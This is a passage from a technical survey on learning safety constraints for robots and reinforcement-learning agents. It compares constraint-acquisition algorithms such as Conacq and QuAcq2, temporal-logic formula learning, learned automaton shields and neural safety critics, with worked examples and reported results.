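| Problem | Conacq.2, cautious | Conacq.2, optimistic | Conacq.1, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schur, 6 balls | 53 | 37 | 70 |
| Schur, 8 balls | 134 | 110 | 123 |
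| Schur, 10 balls | 342 | 263 | 323 |
| Golomb ruler, 4 marks | 95 | 108 | over 1,000 |
| Golomb ruler, 8 marks | 993 | 1,030 | over 1,000 |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

The optimistic strategy did better on the Schur problems, which have many valid solutions, and the cautious one did better on Golomb rulers, which have few. Choosing tests helped most on the four-mark ruler, where random cases are nearly always invalid. It doesn't always reduce the number of cases needed, though. On the two larger Schur problems, the cautious strategy needed slightly more cases than Conacq.1 did with random ones. The optimistic strategy would probably work better in a refinement loop where few candidates are real rules.

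Sometimes no test violates exactly one candidate. For example, if three valves must always have the same setting, then after one safe case with equal settings, the remaining candidates are $\le$ and $\ge$ for each pair of valves. A test where two valves match and the third differs violates two candidates, and a test where all three differ violates three. Conacq.2 therefore treats $t$ as a target and gradually relaxes it until a suitable case exists.

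Constructing a test can also be slow. Bessière and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard. On the eight-mark ruler, constructing each test with the cautious strategy took an average of 11 seconds. Supplying the list of implications reduced the average to about 3 seconds but hardly changed the number of tests.

### Why complete cases may not be enough

Bessière and colleagues also proved that the number of complete cases a learner needs can grow exponentially. A simplified version of their argument uses $n$ pairs of switches. In each pair, the two switches must either match or differ, and the learner must find out which. There are $2^n$ possible models, and each setting of all the switches is valid under exactly one of them. A setting that fails therefore rules out only one model, so in the worst case the learner needs $2^n - 1$ tests, which is more than a million for 20 pairs.

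Their construction adds a third switch position, 2, so that the learner can begin with a safe case in which every switch is at 2. As printed, it lets the learner take a shortcut by setting one pair to 0 and 0 and leaving all the others at 2, which every model accepts. The result then depends only on that one pair, so $n$ tests are enough. Requiring either all switches or none to be at 2 would remove the shortcut, so the theorem still holds. The shortcut works because position 2 takes the other pairs out of the test, which a partial query does directly.

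### How QuAcq2 traces a failure to a rule

A partial query gives values to only some of the variables and asks whether these values already break a rule. With the switches, the learner can ask about one pair at a time, which takes 20 questions for 20 pairs. QuAcq2, the learner that Bessiere and colleagues presented in 2023, combines three procedures:

- GenerateQuery constructs a case that satisfies the learned constraints and violates at least one remaining candidate. If the oracle labels it safe, QuAcq2 drops every candidate it violates.
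- FindScope starts from an unsafe case and works out which variables caused the failure. It leaves out about half of the variables it is examining and asks again. If the rest is still unsafe, the cause lies there. If the rest is safe, the cause involves at least one variable that FindScope left out.
- FindC tries other values for the variables that FindScope identified until it knows which constraint applies to them.

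For example, suppose the learner knows $d \ge m$, has the other eight original candidates and has seen no safe cases. The robot's two recorded failures both satisfy $d \ge m$, so each can stand in for a case from GenerateQuery. A dash marks a variable without a value.

| Question $(d,m,b)$ | Asked by | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2,-)$ | FindScope, after the collision at $(2,2,3)$ | unsafe | distance and move alone explain the collision |
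| $(2,1,-)$ | FindC | safe | $d \le m$ is out, and the learner adds $d \ne m$ |
| $(4,-,2)$ | FindScope, after the flat battery at $(4,3,2)$ | safe | $d \le b$ is out, so move and charge explain the failure |
| $(-,2,2)$ | FindC | safe | $m \ne b$ is out |
| $(-,1,2)$ | FindC | safe | $m \ge b$ is out, and the learner adds $m \le b$ |
| $(3,1,3)$ | GenerateQuery | safe | $d \ne b$ is out |
| $(2,1,3)$ | GenerateQuery | safe | $d \ge b$ is out, and no candidates remain |

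After seven questions, the learner has found the correct model and proved that no other model fits. QuAcq2 identifies the cause of each failure immediately, whereas Conacq.1 needs later safe cases to rule out the other explanations.

The saving grows with the number of variables because FindScope works by halving. If the violated constraint involves $|S|$ of the $n$ variables in the case, FindScope needs at most

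$$2\,|S| \log_2 n$$

questions. On a Sudoku-like puzzle with 81 cells and constraints between two cells, the limit is about 25. Bessiere and colleagues' results work out at fewer than nine per learned constraint. The total number of questions is of the order of $m \log n + b$, where $m$ here stands for the number of constraints in the correct model and $b$ for the number of candidates.

### Question counts and the exam timetable

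The table gives averages over ten runs. Each run started with some known constraints. QuAcq2 removed the candidates that these constraints settled, and the number of candidates in the table includes only those that remained. In a Jigsaw Sudoku, irregular shapes replace the usual 3×3 boxes.

| Problem | Candidates | Known constraints | Learned constraints | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logic puzzle | 2,500 | 50 | 14 | 198 |
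| Golomb ruler, 8 marks | 1,512 | 28 | 70 | 245 |
| Radio frequency assignment | 24,000 | 25 | 100 | 818 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 16,848 | 648 | 163 | 1,744 |
| Exam timetable | 9,960 | 276 | 16 | 260 |

The exam timetable came from an engineering department at the University of Western Macedonia, which had to place 24 exams in 30 time slots. The 276 known constraints stay the same each year. Two exams can't share a slot because there is only one room, and two courses from the same degree programme can't have their exams on the same day. The 16 unknown constraints expressed lecturers' requests, which the person who drew up the timetable found hard to write as constraints. For example, one lecturer lived far from campus and wanted all her exams on two consecutive days.

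QuAcq2 produced its first valid timetable after 159 questions. It reached a model equivalent to the correct one after about 203 and needed another 57 to prove the equivalence. More than half of the 260 questions came from FindScope, and these are unnecessary if a person can point to the clashing exams. Bessiere and colleagues estimate that the timetabler could have reached a valid timetable with about 12 questions from GenerateQuery and 41 very simple ones from FindC.

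The last questions take the longest to construct because useful cases are hard to find when few candidates remain. In one run on the Jigsaw Sudoku, the basic version of QuAcq2 produced 124 cases from GenerateQuery and then nothing more for an hour. A second version, used for the table, fills in as many variables as it can within a second and asks about those. Late in the same puzzle, most of its cases covered only 35 to 45 of the 81 cells.

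### Known constraints are never tested

The more constraints a learner already knows, the fewer questions it needs to ask. Bessiere and colleagues gave QuAcq2 between 0% and 90% of the correct constraints on six problems. On the Jigsaw Sudoku, the number of questions fell from 6,954 to 456. The decrease was roughly proportional to the share of constraints supplied on four of the problems and faster on the other two, because some known constraints implied others.

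QuAcq2 assumes that these constraints are correct. GenerateQuery constructs only cases that satisfy them, so no test can contradict them. If the engineer had included $m \le 2$ in the robot's initial model, the learner would never have requested a three-cell move, and the final model would still forbid it. By contrast, the learner could fix $d \ge m$ by adding $d \ne m$. A learner that treats a handwritten model as known can therefore add missing rules, but it can't remove rules that wrongly forbid safe actions.

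This matters for Spieker's loop, which starts from handwritten rules that may be wrong. An engineer can avoid the problem by putting doubtful rules in the candidate set instead of declaring them known. The safe case $(4,3,4)$ would then remove $m \le 2$. Confirming $d \ge m$ would take a deliberate crash, such as a two-cell move from one cell away, which does little harm in a simulator. The learner would need more questions, so it makes sense to declare a rule known only when nobody has reason to doubt it.

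### Machines that answer the questions

*Une approche programmation par contraintes pour la modélisation et la planification* (Paulin, 2007) uses Conacq to describe the elementary actions of a simulated one-legged robot called TWIG, such as a vertical jump or a landing. The variables are the motor commands and the sensor readings before and after the action. The learned constraints cover when the robot can perform the action, how its motors have to move and what changes as a result. The constraints on when an action is possible are close to safety constraints for an agent.

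A planner then combined the actions into sequences. While the robot carried out a sequence, a control program compared the sensor readings with the values predicted from the constraints. A constraint solver adjusted the next motor commands if the deviation was small, and the planner made a new plan if it was large. The experiments were preliminary, and Paulin gives no figures for the accuracy of the learned constraints.

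In the 2007 work, Conacq learned passively from prepared sets of valid and invalid examples. Paulin, Bessiere and Sallantin (2008) extended the approach in *Automatic Design of Robot Behaviors through Constraint Networks Acquisition*, aiming to save roboticists many hours of manual design. The later system learned actively by querying the robot's simulator, according to *How does the user write down the constraints of a problem?*, a project page from LIRMM, the Montpellier laboratory where Paulin worked. LIRMM also suggests that when engineers want to replace an older program with a constraint model, the program itself could act as the oracle.

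PreCA, a system by Menguy and colleagues, needs no person. It uses Conacq.2 to learn a program's preconditions, the requirements its inputs must meet. For instance, a function that copies $n$ bytes into a memory area of size $s$ requires $n \le s$. According to Bessiere and colleagues, PreCA gets each label by running the program on the inputs that Conacq.2 has chosen.

PreCA's task has the same form as learning safety constraints from a simulator. A program's inputs correspond to a state and an action, and a faulty run corresponds to a failure. PreCA's task is easier in one respect, because a program can usually start with any inputs, whereas an agent has to reach a state before acting in it.

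### When a simulator has to answer a partial query

With a simulator as the oracle, the number of questions matters less than it does with a person, and constructing them may become the bottleneck. Testing needn't take too many runs even when outcomes are random. At the 22 repetitions per question calculated earlier for an outcome that occurs one time in ten, 260 questions would take about 5,700 runs, far fewer than the 30,000 episodes that Tappler and colleagues ran on each grid.

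Partial queries are harder to handle, because a simulator can't run a robot with an unspecified battery level. To answer $(2,2,-)$, it has to fill in the missing charge. It could try all four values, and since every run would end in failure, it would correctly answer "unsafe". But with ten unspecified variables of four values each, it would have to try about a million combinations.

One safe run is enough to answer "safe", because no part of a safe case can violate a rule. The simulator should therefore start with values that are unlikely to break a rule themselves, such as a full battery, like position 2 in the switch example. If every run fails, the answer is less certain, even when the simulator has tried all the combinations. Suppose FindC queries $(-,4,4)$, a four-cell move with a charge of four. The move doesn't break the battery rule, so the correct answer is "safe". But every run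 fails, because the obstacle is never more than four cells away and the robot crashes from every possible distance.

A simulator that returned "unsafe" here would lead QuAcq2 to learn $m < b$ instead of $m \le b$, which would stop the robot from using its last unit of charge. The problem arises because QuAcq2 defines a partial case as safe if its values break no rule among themselves, even if no complete safe case contains them. A simulator can run only complete cases, so it can't always distinguish values that break a rule from values that only lack a safe completion.

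One way around this is to use Conacq.2, which never uses partial queries but may need many more tests. Another is to let the simulator return "I don't know" when every run fails. Bessiere and colleagues mention a modified version of a related learner, MQuAcq-2, that accepts such answers. The simulator can also report the kind of failure. If it reports a collision and the engineer knows that collisions depend only on distance and move, QuAcq2 can skip FindScope. This is risky if another variable, such as a wet floor, also affects collisions.

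### States the simulator cannot reach

A complete case can also be impossible to set up. Suppose the cart starts at rest ten cells from a wall and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. A learner that treats distance and speed as independent variables might request a test with the cart nine cells away and moving at speed 4. The cart can't reach that state from its starting point. If the program can set the simulator's state directly, it can run the test, but the result describes a situation that doesn't arise in the task. Some requested states make no physical sense, such as a robot arm inside a table, and the simulator's response to them may be meaningless.

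If the program can't set the state directly, it has to find a sequence of actions that leads to the state it wants to test. A simpler approach is to test only from saved states and vary the action. The robot's learner could look for a saved state with $d = 3$ and $b = 2$ and test a two-cell move from it. Every such test can be run, but some candidates may stay unresolved because no saved state allows a suitable test. The designer then has to decide whether to keep them.

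An engineer could also use known constraints to describe which states are possible, so that GenerateQuery avoids the others. If this description wrongly excluded a state that the agent can reach, the learner would never test any action there, which is the usual effect of a wrong known constraint.

### Labels have to be right

Simulating one step often isn't enough to label a test. The simulator has to continue the episode and search for actions that avoid failure before it returns a label, as when tracing a recorded failure to its cause.

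Conacq.2 and QuAcq2 assume that every answer is correct. In BayesAcq, a hundred correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. But Conacq.2 and QuAcq2 try to avoid queries whose answers they can already infer, so they collect little evidence that could reveal a mistake.

QuAcq2 may give no warning when the candidate set lacks the true rule. Unlike Conacq.1, it never reports a collapse, and it stops once only one model, up to equivalence, agrees with all the answers so far. In a refinement loop, the agent's later failures provide a check, because a failure that the finished model allows means that an answer was wrong or a relation is missing.

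### Predicting which candidates are real rules

The learners described so far make little use of patterns in what they have already learned. If a warehouse learner has found that robot 1 can't share a cell with robot 2 or robot 3, the same rule probably applies to robots 2 and 3. In *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2024) train a classifier during acquisition to make such predictions. Like GenCon's classifier, it learns from accepted and rejected constraints, but the system retrains it before GenerateQuery produces each new case.

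The learner then looks for a case $e$ that maximises

$$\sum_{c \in \kappa(e)} \big(1 - |\Gamma|\,M(c)\big),$$

where $\kappa(e)$ contains the candidates that the case violates, $|\Gamma|$ is the number of relations, and $M(c)$ is 1 if the classifier considers candidate $c$ likely enough to be a real rule and 0 otherwise. With six relations, each unlikely candidate adds 1 to the score and each likely one subtracts 5. A case that violates ten unlikely candidates scores 10, but only 5 if it also violates a likely one. The learner therefore prefers cases that are probably safe and would remove many candidates at once. When it does expect a failure, it prefers a case with few possible explanations.

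Tsouros and colleagues tested this with GrowAcq, a method that starts with a few variables and gradually adds the rest. They compared four kinds of classifier on a random problem, two Sudoku variants, exam timetables and nurse rosters. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, worked best because they predicted well early on, when there was little training data. Using them to choose the main cases reduced the number of questions by up to 70%, and by 52% on average over the four structured problems. Applying the predictions to FindScope and FindC as well cut another 10% on average, bringing the maximum total reduction to 72%. The longest wait for a question stayed below two seconds when random forests guided only the main cases.

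On the random problem, which had no pattern to learn, the random forest performed about as well as no guidance. This suggests that guidance will help a refinement loop when similar rules apply to many robots or time steps, but not when an agent has a handful of unrelated rules. The predictions affect only which questions the learner asks. Tsouros and colleagues proved that the modified FindScope still identifies the variables of a violated constraint, so a poor prediction wastes tests but doesn't introduce a false rule. Wrong answers from the oracle remain a problem, which they leave to future work.

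### A library for connecting a simulator

Engineers can try these methods with PyConA, an open-source library described in *A CPMpy-based Python library for Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Guns, 2024). It includes QuAcq, MQuAcq-2, GrowAcq and the prediction method above. By default, a person answers the questions, but a programmer can write a new version of the library's Oracle class that passes the questions to other software, such as a simulator.

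For the small robot, the engineer would define $d$, $m$ and $b$ with values from 1 to 4, list the allowed relations and write an oracle that runs the simulator. All the algorithms that Tsouros and Guns list use partial queries, so the oracle would also need code to choose the missing values. PyConA had no passive methods at the time of the paper, though its developers planned to add them, so the engineer would need a separate program to learn from the agent's existing log. The engineer could then give PyConA the resulting rules as known constraints, or keep the doubtful ones as candidates.

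## Learning readable rules from an agent's trajectories

The learners described so far choose constraints from a finite list. This suits the small robot, whose distances are whole numbers from 1 to 4, but a real robot may be 1.37 metres from an obstacle. A learner could round distances to the nearest ten centimetres and list a candidate for every limit up to ten metres, which gives 100 candidates. A circular no-go area has three unknown numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, so the same rounding gives a million candidates. A simpler approach is to fix the form of the rule and let the learner search for the numbers.

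Rules about sequences of events cause a different problem. Waga and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose controller must keep it from running empty or filling up. To protect the hardware, the controller must also wait at least three time steps between valve changes. Whether closing the valve at 50 litres is safe therefore depends on when the valve last moved. If the log records only the water level and the action, the same case can appear with both labels, which makes the version space collapse. An engineer could add a variable for the time since the last change, but would first have to suspect that this time matters.

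Neural networks, covered in the next section, can represent both kinds of limit, but people can't read them as rules, as they can with temporal logic and automata.

### Scoring a run against a formula

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. A formula combines conditions on measured values with operators such as "not", "and", "always" and "eventually". Each run of the agent has a robustness score for a given formula, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula.

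| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| the value $x$ is above $c$ | $x - c$ |
| not $\phi$ | the score of $\phi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ | the lower of the two scores |
| $\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$ | the higher of the two scores |
| always $\phi$ | the lowest score of $\phi$ at any time in the run |
| eventually $\phi$ | the highest score of $\phi$ at any time in the run |

The rule "always stay at least $c$ metres away" is written $G(d \ge c)$, where $G$ stands for "always" and $d$ is the distance to the obstacle. Its score is

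$$\rho = \min_t d_t - c.$$

A robot whose distances are 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 2.5 metres scores 0.2 if $c = 1$ and $-0.3$ if $c = 1.5$. The score depends only on the closest approach, here 1.2 metres, so a person can label the whole run unsafe without marking when it went wrong. *TraCeS* (2025) also learns an unknown constraint from sparse feedback on whole runs, using a credit-assignment module. Its agents performed almost as well as agents that knew the true constraints.

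### Narrowing down a distance limit

Suppose the engineer knows that the robot must keep some distance from an obstacle but doesn't know how much. The log contains four labelled runs:

| Closest approach (m) | Label |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | safe |
| 1.5 | safe |
| 0.6 | unsafe |
| 0.3 | unsafe |

Any $c$ above 0.6 and up to 1.5 classifies all four correctly. Like the version space of a finite learner, this range has a strict end at 1.5 and a permissive end just above 0.6.

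Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this search for formulas with several unknown numbers, $p$. They minimise the balanced misclassification rate

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{safe runs with negative robustness}}{\text{all safe runs}} + \frac{\text{unsafe runs with positive robustness}}{\text{all unsafe runs}}\right).$$

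In the example, setting $c = 1.8$ wrongly rejects one of the two safe runs, so $f = 0.25$. The two fractions have equal weight because a log may contain few failures. With 95 safe runs and five unsafe ones, a formula that accepted every run would misclassify only 5% of them, but $f$ would be 0.5.

Since $f$ changes in jumps, its slope cannot guide the search. Yifru and Baheri therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values of $f$ found so far, then tries the numbers with the largest expected improvement.

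New runs narrow the range further. Suppose the search returns $c = 1.0$ and the agent trains under that limit with a reward for short routes. It will tend to pass the obstacle at about 1.0 metre. If the expert labels this run unsafe, $c$ must be above 1.0. If the learner then tries 1.2, the agent passes at 1.2, and the expert labels that run safe, two rounds will have reduced the width of the range from 0.9 metres to 0.2.

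The agent tends to drive close to the limit, so each new policy tests the value that the learner has just proposed, as a membership query would. But $f$ is zero everywhere in the range, so the search could equally have returned 1.5 at the start. The agent would then have kept at least 1.5 metres away, every run would have been safe, and the learner would have had no evidence that 1.2 metres is enough. Learning the unknown numbers in a formula can therefore leave a false prohibition undetected, just as choosing from a list of candidates can.

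### The loop of policy and formula

Yifru and Baheri describe their method as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\min_p\ f\big(\phi_p, \pi^*_p\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*_p \in \arg\max_{\pi}\big\{\, J^R(\pi) : J^C_p(\pi) \le 0 \,\big\}.$$

The upper level looks for the numbers $p$ that turn the template into the best formula $\phi_p$. The lower level looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J^R$ whose expected number of violations of that formula, $J^C_p$, is zero. The levels depend on each other because the formula shapes the policy, and the policy's runs become data for the next formula. In practice the program alternates between them:

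1. Fit the formula's numbers to the labelled runs, starting with ten safe and ten unsafe ones.
2. Train a policy under the formula.
3. Generate 50 runs with this policy and have an expert label each one.
4. Add the new runs to the data and repeat until enough of the latest 50 are safe.

This is close to the loop that Spieker proposed, with an expert in place of the simulator's failure detector. The main difference is that Yifru and Baheri penalize violations instead of masking forbidden actions. They assign a cost of 1 to each step in a state that violates the formula and multiply the total by a weight $\lambda$, which rises as long as violations exceed the limit. The agent can therefore still break the rule during and after training.

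This form of training has one advantage. Even with a formula such as $G(d \ge c)$, which covers only the moment of failure, the agent learns to avoid earlier mistakes because they lead to later costs. An action mask would need a rule that looks ahead. For the cart in the earlier examples, an engineer could supply the template

$$G\big(d > c\,v(v+1)\big),$$

where $v$ is the cart's next speed. The right value of $c$ is $\tfrac12$ on the dry floor and 1 on the slippery one, and labelled runs on either floor would narrow it down.

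### Results on three simulated tasks

In the first of Yifru and Baheri's tasks, a robot earned rewards for circling quickly while staying between two boundaries. In the second, it drove to a series of goals among eight circular hazards. In the third, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah earned rewards for running fast but had a speed limit. The table compares results for agents trained without a rule, with the true rule and with the learned rule, averaged over three random seeds.

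| Task | Unknown numbers | Average rounds | Violations per episode (no rule / true / learned) | Reward (no rule / true / learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 9 | 390.3 / 1.4 / 8.4 | 111.3 / 54.9 / 57.0 |
| Goal | 16 | 17 | 48.8 / 4.9 / 24.3 | 28.2 / 11.5 / 16.5 |
| Cheetah | 1 | 6 | 957.6 / 1.7 / 0.6 | 10,371 / 2,676 / 2,115 |

The learned rule removed nearly all violations in the circle and cheetah tasks, but only half of them in the goal task. Yifru and Baheri write that their method reached zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks, although none of their averages is zero. They computed the agent's cost during training from the learned formula, so the counts may leave out violations that this formula allows.

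The learned boundaries had both kinds of error. In the circle task, the true boundaries were at $-1.20$ and $1.00$, and the learner placed them at $-0.93$ and $1.064$. The agent therefore had to avoid a safe strip 0.27 units wide on the left and could enter an unsafe strip 0.064 units wide on the right.

For the cheetah, the learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true limit was 3.21, yet the formula classified every labelled run correctly. This is possible if no run in the test data had a top speed between the two limits. An agent that ran at exactly the learned limit would break the true one.

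In the goal task, the learner was given the number of hazards (eight) and their radius (0.4), and had to find only their centres. It placed one centre 0.6 units from its true position, so the learned circle covered only about a seventh of that hazard. Even a perfect formula would have described only this layout. A rule about the distance to any hazard the robot detects would be more likely to work in another room.

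Yifru and Baheri stopped the loop once 90% of the new runs were safe, or 75% in the goal task. With 50 labels per round, this took about 450 labels for the circle, 850 for the goal task and 300 for the cheetah. A person could provide that many labels, but in these experiments a program computed each one from the true formula, so there were no labelling mistakes. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method needs a suitable template and an expert's time, and that it doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

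All three templates apply one condition to every moment of the run. None involves timing, so these results don't show whether the method could learn something like the delay between valve changes.

### Learning the form of the formula too

An earlier version of the method did learn rules with time limits, and it needed no template. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) used an evolutionary algorithm that starts with random formulas, ranks them by how well they separate safe runs from unsafe ones, discards the worse half, and alters and recombines the rest.

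They tested it on grids in which the agent knew neither the goal's position nor the time limit for reaching it. A run counted as safe only if the agent reached the goal within that limit. The agent's reward came only from the robustness of its run and a bonus of 100 for satisfying the current formula.

| Grid | Unsafe runs, first round | Unsafe runs, last round | Runs the final formula misclassified |
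|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 8×8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 10×10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 6% |

The freedom to choose the form of the rule had drawbacks. The learner began with 1,000 labelled runs, compared with 20 in the later version, and the results got worse as the grid grew. Here too, a program computed the labels from the true rule.

Yifru and Baheri also argue theoretically that the loop converges. They argue that the evolutionary search will find the optimal formula if the policy is optimal, and that training will find the optimal policy if the formula is optimal. Each claim has the other's conclusion as its premise, so the argument doesn't establish that a loop starting with a wrong formula and an untrained policy will reach the optimal formula or the optimal policy.

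### A formula learned from safe runs alone

In the master's thesis *Learning Constraints in Robot Trajectories* at the Politecnico di Torino, Tortoioli (2022) tried something close to Spieker's other plan, deriving rules from expert behaviour. Tortoioli's expert was a trained agent.

Tortoioli first trained agents to drive to a series of goals on a flat surface with three, five or ten square hazards. The training algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts a penalty on violations much as Yifru and Baheri's algorithm does. Each trained agent drove 500 test episodes. Tortoioli kept only the episodes without violations and stored the agent's position at every fifth step.

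From these positions, a program had to learn which areas were safe. Its formulas consist of clauses, each a list of inequalities of which at least one must hold. For example, a robot at position $(x,y)$ is outside a square hazard that extends from 1 to 2 in one direction and from 0 to 1 in the other if

$$x < 1 \quad \text{or} \quad x > 2 \quad \text{or} \quad y < 0 \quad \text{or} \quad y > 1.$$

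A complete formula holds only if every clause holds, so ten hazards require ten clauses. The program starts with one clause and four inequalities, then adds more until a solver finds a formula that fits at least 80% of the cases.

The data contained no unsafe positions, so the program generated some. It drew a box around each safe position, picked random points outside all the boxes and treated them as unsafe. The size of the boxes depended on the largest gap between a position and its nearest neighbour. This method assumes that places the expert never visits are dangerous, but the expert may have avoided them for other reasons. Tortoioli notes that an agent that drives in curves leaves few positions in the corners of the area, so the program could wrongly treat the corners as unsafe.

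The procedure worked poorly when there were many hazards. Several of the formulas for the ten-hazard layout identified none of them. Tortoioli then got much better results by dividing the surface into smaller areas, learning a formula for each from 200 positions and combining the formulas.

In the last step, Tortoioli trained new agents in the same layouts, with the formula as a penalty. At each step, the program checked 32 points on two circles around the robot and subtracted

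$$0.1 \times \frac{\text{points that violate the formula}}{32}$$

from the reward. Reaching a goal earned 1 point. The table gives averages over three agents per layout.

| Hazards | Share of the unsafe area that the formula marked | Share of the marked area that was unsafe | Episodes without violations, first agents | Episodes without violations, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
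| 5 | 72% | 65% | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 85% | 55% | 70.2% | 78.9% |

The new agents were safer than the first ones in every layout and earned about the same reward, although they trained for only half as long. But the formulas missed between 15% and 28% of the unsafe area, and with ten hazards, almost half of the area they marked as unsafe was safe.

A small penalty limits the harm from such errors, because a robot that has to cross a wrongly marked area loses at most 0.1 points per step. An action mask built from the same formula could have prevented the robot from reaching goals inside those areas. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2 or 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agents avoided hazards even better but often failed to reach their goals.

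Tortoioli compared the new agents only with the first ones. Comparing them with agents penalized using the true hazard positions would have shown how much the formula's errors reduced safety. Tortoioli also stopped after one pass and did not use the new agents' runs to correct the formula. This would have been difficult because the penalty discouraged the agents from entering the wrongly marked areas.

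CARL (Constraint Acquisition Reinforcement Learning), a 2024 framework by Naderi and Borna, automatically identifies constraints from the agent's experiences and uses them to guide training, according to the paper's abstract. It reached its maximum reward in far fewer steps than standard algorithms, but those algorithms could achieve a higher maximum with enough time. Constraints that wrongly forbid some actions would produce this pattern, by sparing the agent useless exploration early on and later keeping it from the best routes. Correct constraints would also produce it if the highest rewards required unsafe behaviour.

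### Automata learned during training

An automaton describes behaviour as a set of situations, called states, with arrows that show which state follows each action. The water valve rule is a small automaton. Its states count the steps since the valve last changed, and changing it too early leads to a state marked "violation". An engineer can draw this rule without knowing anything about the tank. But to keep the tank from overflowing, the controller also needs to know how the water level responds to the valve.

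The shields of Tappler et al. and Waga et al. use a learned automaton for this second part, but an engineer still supplies the safety rule.

To learn the automaton, both programs first arrange the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that start the same way share a branch until they differ. The tree describes only what has already happened, so the programs then merge points from which the runs continue in similar ways. After merging, a failure at one point also counts as a warning at the points merged with it, so the shield can block an action at a point where the agent has never tried it.

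In the grids of Tappler and colleagues, the program recorded only the type of terrain and which neighbouring tiles were pits, not the agent's exact position. A fall from one slippery tile was therefore evidence about every tile with the same terrain and a pit on the same side. Someone has to choose these features, and if they omit one that matters, the program will treat safe and dangerous tiles alike.

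Their automaton also stores how often each action led to each outcome. The shield uses these frequencies to calculate each action's probability of avoiding a pit for the next two steps. It allows an action if this probability is at least 95% of the safest action's. For example, if the safest action has a 90% chance of avoiding a pit, the agent may take any action with a chance of at least 85.5%. Because the limit is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, even when all of them are risky.

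The shield helped most where the automaton was simpler than the grid. In one set of grids, walls and pits blocked the shortest routes. For each of the three smallest grids, the automaton had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, and the shield made hardly any difference. For the larger grids, the automaton had fewer states than there were tiles, and the shield improved training. On the largest, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000.

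Results were less consistent in grids where the direct route ran beside the pits. On the largest of these, the number of falls differed widely between repetitions until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned automata failed to capture what mattered for safety.

Waga and colleagues instead treat random events as the environment's moves in a game against the agent. Their shield allows an action only if, according to the learned automaton, the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does. Suppose a move has a 1% chance of ending in a pit. Once the program has recorded this outcome, their shield blocks the move. Tappler and colleagues' shield would allow it, because a 99% chance of staying safe is close enough to that of the best alternative.

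Waga and colleagues ran their method 30 times on each of seven tasks, including the water tank, a taxi and a car-racing game. They compared it with training without a shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that also learns a model of the environment but doesn't merge similar situations. On average, their shield led to the fewest training episodes with unwanted behaviour on all seven tasks. In the racing game, it prevented about 77% of the episodes in which the car spun off the road. On a grid with two robots, it reduced unsafe episodes only from about 6,996 to 5,623.

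Merging can improve or worsen the final controller. The table gives the share of test episodes without unwanted behaviour for the three tasks in which at least one controller was not perfectly safe.

| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Two robots on a grid | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Robot on a pavement | 93% | 89% | 89% |

With the shield, the taxi became completely safe and earned a higher reward, but the robots on the grid and the pavement earned less than they did without it. Waga and colleagues attribute this to the program merging harmless situations with dangerous ones, which made the shield block exploration that the agent needed. These false prohibitions made the grid robot less safe and less successful.

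Learning the automaton also lengthens training, by more than two and a half hours in a driving task. Waga and colleagues proved that a shield built from a correct automaton prevents every violation. But the program can learn a correct automaton only if the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows, in episodes long enough to reach every state. Until then the agent will still fail sometimes, because both programs learn about dangers from recorded failures.

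## Learning constraints as neural networks

A neural network can learn a constraint without the hand-chosen features that the automata needed or the hand-written templates that most of the formulas needed. Most commonly, the network takes a state and an action and returns a probability of failure, and a program forbids the action if the probability is too high. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues works this way. In another form, the network takes only the state and returns a limit on the action, such as "accelerate by no more than 0.3".

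The training signal can be as simple as whether an episode has ended in failure, which is all that Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use in *Arrive and Survive*. For each recorded state and action, they draw a random number of steps and label the pair 1 if the agent was still going after that many steps and 0 if it had failed. From these labels, a network learns how likely the agent is to survive. If an action leads to failure after $L$ more steps, the correct value for that run is $1-\gamma^L$, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.10 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. The policy then favours actions with high values, though it can still choose others. The method improved survival across twelve simulated robot tasks, and in nine of them the agents spent clearly more time at their goals than agents trained with the original algorithm.

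### What a network gains and loses

A network can work directly on raw inputs such as laser distance readings and needs no candidate set, so an engineer doesn't have to guess in advance which relations between which variables matter.

However, nobody can read the constraints a network has learned. If Conacq.1 wrongly keeps $m \ne b$, an engineer can find it in the list of constraints and ask why the robot may not use its last unit of charge. In a network, the same mistake is spread over thousands of weights and shows up only in how the network classifies particular cases. The learner also can't prove that only one model remains, as QuAcq2 can, because many different settings of the weights can fit the same log and still classify other cases differently.

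A network may even misclassify failures that are already known. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to build the known failures into the network's output:

$$\hat V(s) = c(s) - R(s), \qquad R(s) \ge 0.$$

Here $c(s)$ is a known function that is negative in failure states, and the network learns only the correction $R(s)$. A state counts as safe if $\hat V(s)$ is positive. The correction can only lower $\hat V(s)$, so known failure states are never classified as safe, even if the network is trained poorly.

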